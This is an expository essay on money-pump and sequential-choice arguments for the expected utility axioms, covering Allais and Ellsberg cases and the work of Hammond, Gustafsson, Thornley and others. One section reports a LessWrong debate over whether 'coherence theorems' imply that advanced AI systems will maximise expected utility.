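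This agent probably does not violate independence. One commenter noted that an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility of wealth turns down the same gamble, because the expected change in utility is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05 a round. Ihor replied that the two theories differ when gambles add or subtract fixed sums, since ergodicity economics then implies risk neutrality while the maximiser remains cautious. The commenter answered that the difference almost disappears for many small bets, and that an agent who is risk-neutral about large ones may be ruined, which is bad for growth.

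Another commenter raised the more basic objection that expected-utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To show that growth-maximisers are resolute in McClennen's sense, Ihor would need a case in which an agent who considers only what can still happen would want to change plans, but a growth-maximiser keeps to the original plan. The two-stage game is such a case for a risk-weighted player, but the coin gamble is not one for a growth-maximiser.

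Ihor's defence of Allais's preferences has a similar problem. He argues that someone with a 90% chance of a large sum has a safety net and so can gamble with the remaining 10%, whereas someone who will probably get nothing should play safe. As one reader pointed out, people with Allais's preferences do the opposite. They take the certain million when the other 89% also pays a million, and gamble when it pays nothing. The player in the two-stage game also gambles when she will probably get nothing. Another reader doubted that the 90% chance provides a safety net, because a gamble in the remaining 10% that might halve your wealth is just as likely to do so whatever the other 90% pays.

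One objection in the comments is that resolute choice in general gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes her plan. Suppose two resolute players have the same preferences, but one hears about the game before the draw and the other only after surviving it. The first keeps to the Risky plan she has already adopted, while the second has no earlier plan to keep and takes Safe. They face the same options with the same chances, and both care only about money, yet they choose differently because they learned the rules at different times.

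Ihor finds further support in updateless decision theory, which members of LessWrong developed. An updateless agent chooses the best single policy to cover every observation she might make, and follows it whatever she observes. In a 2022 comment that Ihor quotes, Scott Garrabrant wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about possibilities once they observe that those didn't happen. An updateless player would indeed take Risky after surviving. But a reader replied that such an agent can still satisfy independence when she chooses her policy. Updatelessness gives the player a reason to carry out whichever plan she ranked highest before the draw, but no reason to rank the plans by risk-weighted utility instead of expected utility.

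## The premises that turn sure losses into an argument for independence

A player who pays $10 to commit to Risky ends up $10 worse off in every state than if she had taken Risky for free. To conclude from this that rational preferences must satisfy independence, a critic also needs assumptions about how she chooses, what else she could have done and which losses count against her. Most of the players who have escaped the seller so far did so by rejecting one of these assumptions.

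### Eight premises in one sale

The sale has the same form as the game that *Money-Pump Arguments* uses against violations of independence. Before the draw, the player prefers the Risky plan to the Safe plan by 480 to 468.75, but she foresees that if she survives, she will prefer Safe to Risky by 3,000 to 2,880. The critic's case against her uses eight premises:

- Choices follow present preferences. The player expects to take Safe after surviving because she will prefer it then. A resolute chooser expects to keep to her plan, so she doesn't need the commitment.
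- Separability. The values of 3,000 and 2,880 ignore the risk that the player has already survived. Machina's survivor takes that risk into account and still prefers Risky, so she doesn't need the commitment either.
- Compound lotteries reduce to simple ones. The value of 480 treats a 25% chance of an 80% chance as a 20% chance. Someone who evaluates the game one stage at a time sees a 25% chance of a gamble worth 2,880, and values it at 0.15625 × 2,880 = 450. She plans Safe and takes Safe.
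- Foresight through backward induction. A myopic chooser expects to carry out whichever plan she likes best now, so she sees no point in paying for a commitment.
- Preferences stay fixed. Suppose a man values money linearly before the draw but knows that surviving will make him cautious enough to want Safe. He also buys the commitment. But he satisfies independence before the draw and again after it, so his loss is no evidence against people who violate it.
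- Small payments leave the ranking intact. The player prefers the Risky plan by 11.25, so a fee of $10 doesn't change her mind. Someone who prefers it but wouldn't give up a cent for it never buys.
- An agent might face any lottery. The critic judges the player by what she would do if a casino offered this game and a seller offered this commitment. Manski's decision maker, who only wants to choose well from his actual options, doesn't accept that test.
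- Rationality forbids dominated plans. The critic faults the player for getting $10 less in every state than the free Risky plan would have given her. Seidenfeld replies that the free plan wasn't open to her, and Thoma points out that someone who values certainty for its own sake may reject even statewise dominance.

Some of these escapes fail when the seller changes the offer. The myopic chooser refuses the commitment but pays both fees when the seller offers to move a switch. The player who evaluates one stage at a time values a single draw with a 20% chance of $4,000 at 480, but a two-stage gamble with the same overall chances at 450. If she holds the two-stage gamble, she will pay $10 to have one random number settle both stages at once. The same numbers win either way, so she ends up $10 worse off in every state.

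Refusing all small payments isn't a complete defence either. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers an agent who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as coins, and whose preference is too weak to justify giving up a whole one. A seller can instead ask this agent to accept a small probability of losing a coin. The seller then collects only sometimes, but still risks nothing.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

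Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without any seller or payment. As Hammond explained in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), the derivation starts with a behaviour norm, a rule that gives a non-empty set of permitted moves at every choice point of a decision tree. The norm must meet three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it covers every logically possible finite tree.
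- Consistency: it permits the same moves at a choice point whether we treat that point as part of the original tree or as part of a smaller tree containing only what can still happen.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, the norm leads to the same lotteries in both.

Hammond proves that a norm meeting all three conditions always selects the best available lotteries according to some complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Conversely, any such ranking yields a norm that meets the conditions.

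Comparing two trees shows where independence comes from. In one, the player chooses between Safe and Risky after surviving the draw. In the other, she chooses at the start between a ticket with a 25% chance of $3,000 and a ticket with a 20% chance of $4,000. Both trees offer the same two lotteries. Suppose the norm permits only Safe when there is no draw. Consistency then requires it to permit only Safe after the draw, which, viewed from before the draw, is a 25% chance of $3,000. Consequentialism therefore requires it to permit only the first ticket in the other tree. The reasoning doesn't depend on the amounts or on the 25%, so it applies to any two lotteries mixed with the same chance of any third.

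The sophisticated player meets the consistency condition, because she takes Safe with or without a draw. But she picks the second ticket, so she violates consequentialism. The resolute player satisfies consequentialism, because she gets a 20% chance of $4,000 in both trees. To do this she has to take Risky after the draw when she would have taken Safe without one, which violates the consistency condition.

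Hammond calls consistency almost tautological because an agent who reaches a later choice point faces only the rest of the tree. An earlier recommendation doesn't bind her unless keeping a resolution matters in itself, in which case keeping it belongs in the consequences. He defends consequentialism the same way, and admits that it too becomes a tautology if consequences may include anything. He would rather critics argued about what to count as a consequence. That reply doesn't work against a player who cares only about money, because her consequences are already settled. She denies that choosing after the draw and choosing a ticket must be equivalent. Hammond also counts a lottery as available if some strategy would lead to it, whether or not the agent would carry that strategy out, which is exactly what Seidenfeld disputes.

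A later version of the argument, in Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), puts the conclusion in terms of regret. Hammond takes the idea from Savage, who first gave Allais's answers and then decided that they were a mistake. Savage compared himself to a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and feels that it hardly matters if a radio brings the price to $2,228.41, but then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Regret here means recognising an error that was avoidable in advance, so someone who makes a good bet and loses it has nothing to regret. Hammond proves that a family of preferences allows behaviour to avoid such regret in every finite tree if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

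In this theorem, Hammond defines one option as at least as good as another if choosing it from the pair would not be regrettable, and he assumes that at least one option in any pair is not regrettable. Completeness follows directly, and an agent who has no view about two holidays counts as indifferent between them.

Even with completeness, Hammond's three conditions don't yield expected utility. Someone who ranks lotteries by the chance of $4,000, and looks at the chance of $3,000 only to break ties, satisfies independence. But no utility function fits her, because she prefers any chance of $4,000, however small, to a sure $3,000. Hammond adds a continuity condition to rule out such preferences.

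We can also divide the argument into three smaller principles: separability, timing independence and reduction. The economist Robin Cubitt discussed the sequential case for expected utility in 1996, and later tested the first two principles with Starmer and Sugden. Anyone who accepts all three and takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 must also choose the 25% ticket. Hammond's consequentialism combines timing independence with reduction. The player in the running game accepts separability and reduction, so she disagrees with Hammond about timing independence.

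### Gustafsson's sequential dominance argument

Hammond's conditions concern behaviour across different trees, whereas Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, looks for a conflict within one tree. He begins with a weak version of independence, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, she must not prefer a mixture of Y and Z to the same mixture of X and Z. He needs only two premises to defend it.

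According to the Principle of Prospect Guidance, a rational agent doesn't follow a plan if she prefers the lottery she would get from another available plan. This applies at every point she might reach, and a plan is available if she can intentionally follow it. Under the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation.

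The original two-stage game is enough to create the conflict, without fees or any appeal to dominance. Before the draw, the player prefers Risky, so she must not follow Safe. After the draw, she prefers Safe, so she must not follow Risky. She has no third plan, so she violates Prospect Guidance whatever she does.

This version doesn't apply to everyone with Allais's preferences, however. Those preferences are between mixtures, and someone can have them without preferring either of the lotteries inside the mixtures to the other. Gustafsson therefore defends another condition, Independence for Constant Prospects. Suppose an agent prefers a mixture of X and U to a mixture of Y and U with the same probabilities. If we replace U with V in both mixtures, the agent must not prefer the one containing Y.

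The player in the running game also violates this condition. Let X be Safe, Y be Risky, and the chance of getting one of them be 25%. If U is a sure $3,000, she compares a sure $3,000 with a lottery that gives a 5% chance of $0, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. She values the lottery at r(0.95) × 3,000 + r(0.20) × 1,000 = 2,898.75, so she prefers the sure $3,000. If V is $0, she prefers the plan to take Risky, as usual, by 480 to 468.75. With the player's numbers, Gustafsson's argument runs as follows.

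1. A small enough loss leaves both preferences intact. She still prefers a sure $2,990 to the lottery worth 2,898.75, and she still prefers the Risky plan, now worth 470 after a $10 deduction, to the Safe plan. Gustafsson calls this premise Continuity of Strict Preference.
2. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the player chooses between a sure $2,990 and the lottery worth 2,898.75. On tails, she chooses between the Risky plan minus $10 and the Safe plan.
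3. By Prospect Guidance, she gives up $10 on heads and also on tails.
4. Before the toss, we compare the plan to give up $10 in both cases with the plan to give it up in neither.

| Probability | Gives up $10 in both cases | Gives up nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,990 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $2,990 | $3,000 |
| 40% | −$10 | $0 |

5. Every result of the first plan corresponds to an equally likely result of the second plan that is $10 better. By a premise called the Weak Principle of Equiprobable Dominance, she must prefer the second plan.
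6. By Prospect Guidance, she must therefore not follow the first plan. But she has to follow it to satisfy the same principle after the toss.
7. Her preferences force her to violate a requirement of rationality, so by Preferential Invulnerability they are irrational.

Buchak accepts a stronger premise than the dominance premise, so her followers can't object to dominance and have to reject Prospect Guidance or Preferential Invulnerability. A resolute player follows the better plan and acts against her preference after the toss. A sophisticated player gives up the $10 both times and says that the better plan was never a real option. Gustafsson rules out the sophisticated player's reply by defining availability in terms of what the agent can intentionally do, not what she will do. He answers the objection that nobody chooses a plan while a coin is in the air by pointing out that we could add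 an earlier choice between facing this game and getting the worse lottery directly. The player would still end up with the worse lottery.

The first plan isn't dominated statewise. In the state where the coin lands heads and Risky would lose if played, giving up $10 leaves the player with $2,990, while refusing leaves her with nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* addresses this by adding an earlier offer. Before the toss, a seller offers to cancel both later offers for $5. The player foresees that she would otherwise give up $10, so she pays. She then has $5 less in every state than if she had refused every offer. Unlike the 2020 argument, this version relies on backward induction.

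### Why expected utility needs a stronger version

Showing that Allais's preferences are irrational does not establish expected utility, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the full independence axiom. Weaker versions of the axiom forbid an agent to reverse her preference between the mixtures, but allow her to become indifferent between them.

Gustafsson constructs a strange theory to prove that the difference matters. It divides outcomes into good, cancelling and neutral ones, and values a lottery at the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a cancelling one, or at 0 if the result is negative. A good outcome is then worth 1 and a neutral outcome 0, but an equal mixture of either with a cancelling outcome is worth 0, so the preference for the good outcome disappears. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and both weaker versions of independence,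 but it doesn't maximise expected utility.

To exclude such cases, Gustafsson turns indifference into a reversal of preference. Suppose a player is indifferent between the Safe and Risky plans before the draw but prefers Safe after it, and would still prefer Safe then if it paid $1 less. With that reduction, the Safe plan offers a 25% chance of $2,999 instead of $3,000. This is worse than the original Safe plan, which she finds as good as the Risky plan, so before the draw she prefers the Risky plan to the reduced Safe plan. After the draw she prefers the reduced Safe to Risky, so the two-premise argument applies to her.

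This step adds three premises: Continuity of Strict Preference, transitivity, and a stronger dominance principle, on which a lottery improves if one possible result improves and the rest stay the same. The argument also needs completeness, because an agent might prefer Safe after the draw but not rank the plans at all. In 2020 Gustafsson thought arguments of this kind probably couldn't establish completeness. So the case against Allais's preferences is stronger than the case for expected utility, and someone could accept the first without the second.

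### Ambiguity and the Ellsberg pattern

So far, the player has known all the probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

| Ticket | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

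Many people prefer the red ticket to the black one but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the ticket whose chance of winning they know. If people only want the better chance of $100, no probabilities fit these preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

Gustafsson's 2020 paper applies its argument to this pattern by treating the chance of drawing red or black as an unknown probability. But people who dislike ambiguity may not have probabilities for such events. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, therefore assume only preferences between bets. Their main premise, Learning Elimination, is that once an agent has learned something, her preferences between bets depend only on what those bets pay in the cases that remain possible.

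Suppose the person with Ellsberg's preferences will learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the red and black tickets both pay nothing and the other two both pay $100, so she is indifferent within each pair. If it isn't, completeness implies that she finds black at least as good as red, or red at least as good as black. In the first case, she prefers red now although she knows that she will find black at least as good whatever she learns. In the second case, she must also find "red or yellow" at least as good as "black or yellow", because when the ball isn't yellow, these tickets pay the same as red and black respectively. That conflicts with her original preference for "black or yellow". So one of her two original preferences is sure to disappear or reverse, whatever she learns.

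In the first case, suppose she holds a red ticket on which she owes $1. For another $1, she can keep the ticket and not be told anything about the ball. If she refuses, she will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then exchange the red ticket and its debt for a black ticket with no debt. She would exchange after either answer, because if the ball is yellow she saves $1, and if it isn't, she already finds black at least as good without counting the debt. So refusing will leave her with the black ticket. If she prefers the red ticket to the black one by more than $2, she pays the extra $1. She could have kept the red ticket without paying the extra $1 by turning down every offer.

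Ordinary backward induction assumes that the agent will choose rationally at every later point, including points she can reach only by making a mistake. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that she has little reason to expect this of herself after she has chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson avoid the problem because no further choice follows the payment. Suppose that the agent chooses rationally at the start and refuses to pay. Then she reaches the later choice without having made a mistake and will choose rationally there too. She can foresee that this leads to the black ticket, which she likes less than paying. Refusing was therefore irrational, which contradicts the assumption that she chose rationally at the start, so she pays. The sale of a commitment to Risky has the same structure, since the player makes no more choices after buying it.

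The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein claimed in 2009 that ambiguity-averse agents can avoid dominated choices by foreseeing their own behaviour. Elga and Gustafsson use their game to answer that claim for agents with complete preferences, and they describe a separate game for agents without foresight. But their argument doesn't cover someone who considers ambiguity only to break ties, because such a person won't pay even a small amount to avoid it.

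Many defenders of Ellsberg's preferences can accept Learning Elimination, since it concerns preferences after the news and doesn't presuppose the sure-thing principle. An agent like Machina's would reject it, because she lets what might have happened affect her later preferences. A resolute chooser can accept it and still keep the red ticket. The argument requires less foresight than earlier ones, but both of these agents can still avoid its conclusion.

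### Schwarz's question about a general rule

All these arguments describe agents whose goals make the relevant lotteries easy to define. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz asks whether such arguments can support expected utility as a general rule of choice, whatever an agent cares about. The usual argument is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that anyone who violates them is disposed to make choices that leave her worse off than she needed to be.

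Schwarz thinks both steps become doubtful without limits on what people may care about. As with the mother's treat, some of the lotteries the theorem needs make no sense if an outcome includes how it came about. An agent with no preferences over those lotteries technically violates the axioms, but that need not lead her to choose badly. The sequential games have a related problem, because they place the same outcome at several points in a tree. If the player cared about having turned down a sure $3,000, a critic couldn't treat the $0 after refusing Safe and the $0 after losing the draw as the same outcome.

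As a repair, he proposes testing the rule on someone who cares only about money. Philosophers already do this with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted in advance. They stipulate that the agent wants only money, and if she would choose badly by following a decision rule, they reject that rule for everyone. Similarly, if a rule leads a money-only agent into an avoidable loss, it is a bad way to pursue money and so can't be the correct general rule. The player in the two-stage game cares only about money.

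The test has to leave her exact utility for money open. Suppose we stipulated that she values each dollar equally, but she ranked lotteries by the average square root of the winnings. She would fail to maximise expected utility as we had defined it, but her preferences would satisfy all four axioms, so the sequential arguments could not count against her. Schwarz therefore stipulates only that she prefers more money to less and cares about nothing else. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem supplies a utility function, and he hopes it correctly represents how much she wants different amounts of money.

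Even if that hope is justified, the result covers only agents who care about nothing but money and are choosing between lotteries. To extend it to everyone, Schwarz appeals to simplicity. The correct general rule must match expected utility in these cases, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove expected utility is the correct rule. A rival rule could match it on every gamble for money but differ on the case of the mother who wants to toss a coin for the treat, and this argument would give no reason to reject the rival except its complexity.

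## Money pumps for transitivity, completeness and continuity

If the player in the two-stage game changes her preferences to satisfy independence, she still might not maximise expected utility, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires three other axioms. Independence alone allows someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as long as she keeps those preferences in every mixture.

She can also satisfy independence without being able to rank every pair of lotteries. Suppose she has two advisers who maximise different utility functions, and she prefers one lottery to another exactly when both advisers do. If both prefer X to Y, both also prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z, so she satisfies independence. But when the advisers disagree, she can't rank the options, so no single utility function represents her preferences.

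The other axioms therefore need their own defence. Gustafsson's argument for full independence also assumes completeness and transitivity, so it is only as strong as the case for those two.

### A cycle over three cups of coffee

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone choosing between coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) and three lumps (C). She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. So she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

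Suppose each of these preferences is worth more than $1 to her. A café owner gives her A, then offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, at $1 per trade. If she refuses an offer, the owner makes no further offers.

| Her choices | Cup she ends up with | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first trade | A | $0 |
| Accepts one trade | C | $1 |
| Accepts two trades | B | $2 |
| Accepts all three trades | A | $3 |

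A myopic chooser accepts every trade and pays $3 for the cup she started with. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. She sees that if she holds B, she will pay to get A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and $1 poorer. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse. The first trade is then a choice between keeping A and paying $1 for C, and she accepts it. She ends up with a cup she prefers to the original, even after paying, so the owner hasn't exploited her.

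The owner could get around this by repeating any offer she refuses, up to a total of three offers. Backward induction then leads her to make all three trades. But this version is open to Binmore's objection that she has little reason to trust herself after a mistake. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids the problem with a different set of offers, which Gustafsson later called the Upfront Money Pump:

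1. She may pay $1 to keep A and end the dealings.
2. If she refuses, she may exchange A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she may exchange A for C at no charge.

At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is choosing between A for $1 and B for nothing. She prefers A by more than $1, so she pays, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Paying ends the dealings, so Binmore's objection doesn't apply. If her preferences between the cups don't depend on how much money she has, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until she pays more than $1,000,000.

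She might try to escape by following a rule called self-regulation, under which she avoids, where possible, any option that could lead to something she wouldn't have picked from the full menu. She would never pick A for $1 from a menu that includes A for free, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson thinks the backward-induction argument still applies to her, but he also designs a pump with chance events for people who follow this rule. At its first offer, both options lead to gambles she wouldn't have picked from the full menu, so the rule gives her no reason to refuse the payment.

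### Cycles that include ties

These pumps show less than defenders of expected utility need. Mongin (2012) pointed out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference, while transitivity also excludes other patterns. Suppose the coffee drinker stops worrying about sugar and cares only about taste. She is now indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but still prefers three to one. She won't pay $1 to keep the cup with one lump, because she likes the other cups at least as much.

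One solution is to turn the ties into strict preferences by taking a little money away from one of the tied options. This works if even a small loss always breaks a tie. But that assumption is a special case of transitivity, and someone who rejects transitivity may reject it too. For example, she might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1.

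Gustafsson's other solution uses gambles. Suppose a die determines how many lumps the coffee drinker gets.

| Gamble | Die shows 1 | Die shows 2 or 3 | Die shows 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Second | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Third | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

The first gamble is better than the second if the die shows 4, 5 or 6 and just as good otherwise, so by statewise dominance she should prefer the first. For the same reason, she should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the owner can use the Upfront Money Pump with gambles in place of cups. The unequal chances matter if she ranks options only by their probabilities. If each column had a chance of one third, all three gambles would be the same lottery, and dominance would require her to prefer that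 lottery to itself.

This rules out cycles that include ties without assuming completeness. It doesn't quite establish transitivity, because she might find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but have no view about how A compares with C. Gustafsson needs completeness to exclude that case.

### An egg, a wedding album and a dollar

Elliott Thornley, who writes on LessWrong as EJT, gives an example much like the two holidays. The owner of a Fabergé egg has no view about how it compares with her long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. If she is offered a choice between them, she still has to pick something, but her pick doesn't show that she is indifferent.

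Let A-plus be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A-plus to A, but has a gap between B and each of them. She starts with A-plus. A dealer offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A. If she accepts both, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

Her preferences permit both swaps, since neither gives her something she likes less than what she hands over. But they don't require either swap, so she could keep A-plus, or take the album and stop there. The scheme is also risky for the dealer, who may end up just trading away the album. In the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, the coffee drinker would have to act against a preference to avoid paying.

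Gustafsson tries to strengthen the argument by identifying which of the two swaps was the mistake. He argues that it can't have been the second, because A was no worse than B and she could no longer get A-plus. If making both swaps is irrational and her preferences aren't, the mistake must have been the first swap. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later. So even if she would have kept B, she shouldn't have given up A-plus to reach a choice that might leave her with A.

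This precaution protects her from the dealer's two swaps but exposes her to a longer series of offers. Suppose she starts with only the egg, and that a difference of a dollar or two never settles her choice between the egg and the album.

| Offer | Result if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the egg, pays $1 |
| 2 | Keeps the egg, pays $2 |
| 3 | Gets the album in exchange for the egg |
| 4 | Gets the album in exchange for the egg, pays $1 |

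Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all four leaves her with the egg for free. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third could lead to the album minus $1, but not to anything she prefers to the album. Precaution therefore requires her to take the album at the third offer. This means that at the second offer she may choose either the egg minus $2 or the album. Refusing the first offer could then lead to the egg minus $2, but not to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so precaution requires her to pay $1 for the egg she already had.

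### Never taking what is worse than a refused option

As a defence, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. In the dealer's first scheme, she may give up A-plus for the album, but she won't then exchange the album for A. Refusing that exchange doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to the album.

The rule also works on the four offers. At the fourth offer, she has already refused the album for free, so she can't choose the album minus $1 and keeps the egg. The third offer is therefore a choice between the album and the egg, both free, and she may pick either. At the second, she has already refused to pay $1 for the egg, so she can't pay $2 for it. If she refuses the first offer, then, she will end up with either the egg or the album and pay nothing. The rule doesn't forbid her to pay the first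 $1, since she hasn't refused anything yet. But she now has no reason to pay it, because refusing can't lead to anything she likes less than the egg minus $1, and it may lead to the egg for free. So if she follows Gustafsson's own precaution, she will refuse.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires someone to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows all the offers in advance and she reasons backwards. If it did, it would have to forbid an option because she likes it less than something she refused, and leave her only with options she likes even less than the forbidden one. By transitivity, she would like everything still available less than what she had refused. But she would have foreseen this, so she wouldn't have refused it.

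Thornley credits John Wentworth with an alternative rule, which is to trade only for something one prefers. This also blocks the dealer's two swaps. But suppose someone starts with the egg alone and can exchange it for the album, then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Wentworth's rule prevents the first swap, so she misses out on a free dollar. Thornley's rule allows both swaps.

The mildest version of resolute choice, following a plan unless one prefers not to, works in a similar way. Gustafsson accepts that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why it should. When the agent reaches the fourth offer, she doesn't prefer the egg to the album minus $1. Her only reason not to plan for the album minus $1 was that she could have had the album for free, which is no longer possible. Choosing the album minus $1 now would make her earlier refusal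 look foolish, but it wouldn't be a mistake in itself.

This is a good objection to the claim that she must follow the rule, but a less convincing argument that her preferences will cost her money. If she may choose either option at the fourth offer, she may choose the one the rule recommends, and if she knows she will, she has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson applies his precaution even to someone who is certain what she will do later, since his argument for it makes no assumptions about her beliefs. But it seems strange to require her to pay $1 to prevent a choice she knows she won't make.

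The defence doesn't extend to agents with the other preferences that money pumps target. In the Upfront Money Pump, the coffee drinker could use Thornley's rule to refuse every offer, but at the last offer she would have to keep A even though she prefers C. The player in the two-stage game has the same problem. If she refuses to pay for a commitment, she can follow the rule only by taking Risky against her preference.

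### Whether there are coherence theorems

Thornley introduced the rule in a larger argument about artificial agents. Writers on AI safety have often said that "coherence theorems" prove that anyone who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Many infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because they won't pursue dominated strategies. Thornley replies that no such theorems exist.

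He goes through the usual candidates. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in similar results by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences over results in each circumstance are complete and transitive.

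Several commenters objected. Adele Lopez thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. She preferred Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser description of one as a theorem that an agent who avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Thornley answered that people can use the name as they like, but on any definition, the theorems either don't exist or don't support the conclusion about advanced AI.

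Yudkowsky compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that fails to maximise expected utility and still isn't dominated. Thornley offered an agent that has a gap like the one between the egg and the album and follows his rule. Yudkowsky also insisted that passing up free money counts as being dominated. Another commenter replied that an agent with no preference between an apple and a banana can still trade an apple for a banana and $10,000.

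Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq argued that behaviour is what matters, and that an agent who always acts consistently with its past choices will look as if it had complete preferences, whatever is happening inside it. Thornley replied that we can't tell whether behaviour is self-defeating without knowing what the agent cares about. Someone who keeps paying to exchange vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if she cares about flavours, but not if she cares about the sequence of trades.

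He also thinks it matters when an agent fills the gaps in its preferences. His rule settles them one at a time, as offers come up, so an agent with many gaps could behave quite differently from an expected-utility maximiser for a long time. One commenter suggested that such an agent might behave as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and maximised that function until the game ended.

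Thornley seems to be right that the theorems don't exist, since none of the commenters produced one that derives completeness from avoiding domination. He also suggests that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps haven't established the other three axioms either. That is true of Gustafsson's arguments for the full axioms, but his arguments against cycles and against Allais's preferences don't assume completeness.

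Thornley has also become less sure of his assumption that artificial agents know in advance what trades they will face. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Without advance knowledge, it might pick C over A, pay a penny to exchange C for B, and pay another penny to exchange B for A. Thornley concedes that this may be a reason to expect advanced AI systems to have transitive preferences. His defence also depends on this assumption, because without advance knowledge he can't guarantee that his rule never requires an agent to act against a preference.

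### Paying a fixed price for a tiny chance

Continuity is the only axiom for which Gustafsson doesn't claim to have a money pump. The earlier player who ranks lotteries by the chance of the $4,000 prize, and looks at other money only to break ties, satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity.

Suppose she holds a sure $3,000. A seller offers her a one-in-a-million chance of getting the $4,000 prize instead, for $100, and she accepts. The seller gains $100 for a chance that costs him, on average, a tenth of a cent. He could charge the same for one chance in a billion.

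This isn't a sure loss, because if she wins she has $3,900 instead of $3,000. The seller can make winning as unlikely as he wants, but she wouldn't pay without some chance of it, so he can only get close to exploiting her.

The same thing happens when someone would give up anything to avoid an outcome. Gustafsson imagines a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death to get the second. Suppose she has two candy bars and a tiny risk of death. She will give up the same amount to remove the risk, however small it is.

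Gustafsson needs a new principle to call these trades irrational. It forbids paying a fixed amount for a trade that is arbitrarily likely to leave one with what one already had, minus the payment. He admits that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for something one could have kept for free. One could also object that the trade makes sense for an agent who finds the prize infinitely better than everything else. Gustafsson replies that she would then pay any finite amount for any increase in her chance of getting it, which he finds fanatical. That may be fanatical, but it follows from her preferences, and she could accept it.

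Each case involves a single trade, so the agent can't escape the argument through foresight or resolute choice. But for the same reason, the argument can't rest on how her choices fit together over time. It depends entirely on whether we find the trade itself unreasonable.

### What remains without continuity

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Fallenstein doesn't think a coherent agent has to satisfy continuity, and says the best argument for the axiom is that accepting it makes no practical difference. If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent who satisfies the other three axioms still has a utility function, but it describes only her most important concern.

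To find this function, Fallenstein defines a stronger kind of preference. Lottery X is "much better" than lottery Y if the agent would still prefer X after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities of both. This stronger ranking satisfies continuity as well as independence, so a utility function represents it. The agent prefers whichever lottery has more expected utility, and if two are equal, she may still prefer one because of some lesser concern.

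For the player who cares above all about the prize, winning it has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, so an option's expected utility is her chance of winning. Before the draw, planning Risky has an expected utility of 0.2 and planning Safe has 0. After the draw, the values are 0.8 and 0. She chooses Risky both times and never pays to change her plan. But this utility function can't represent her preference for $3,000 over nothing, since both have utility 0.

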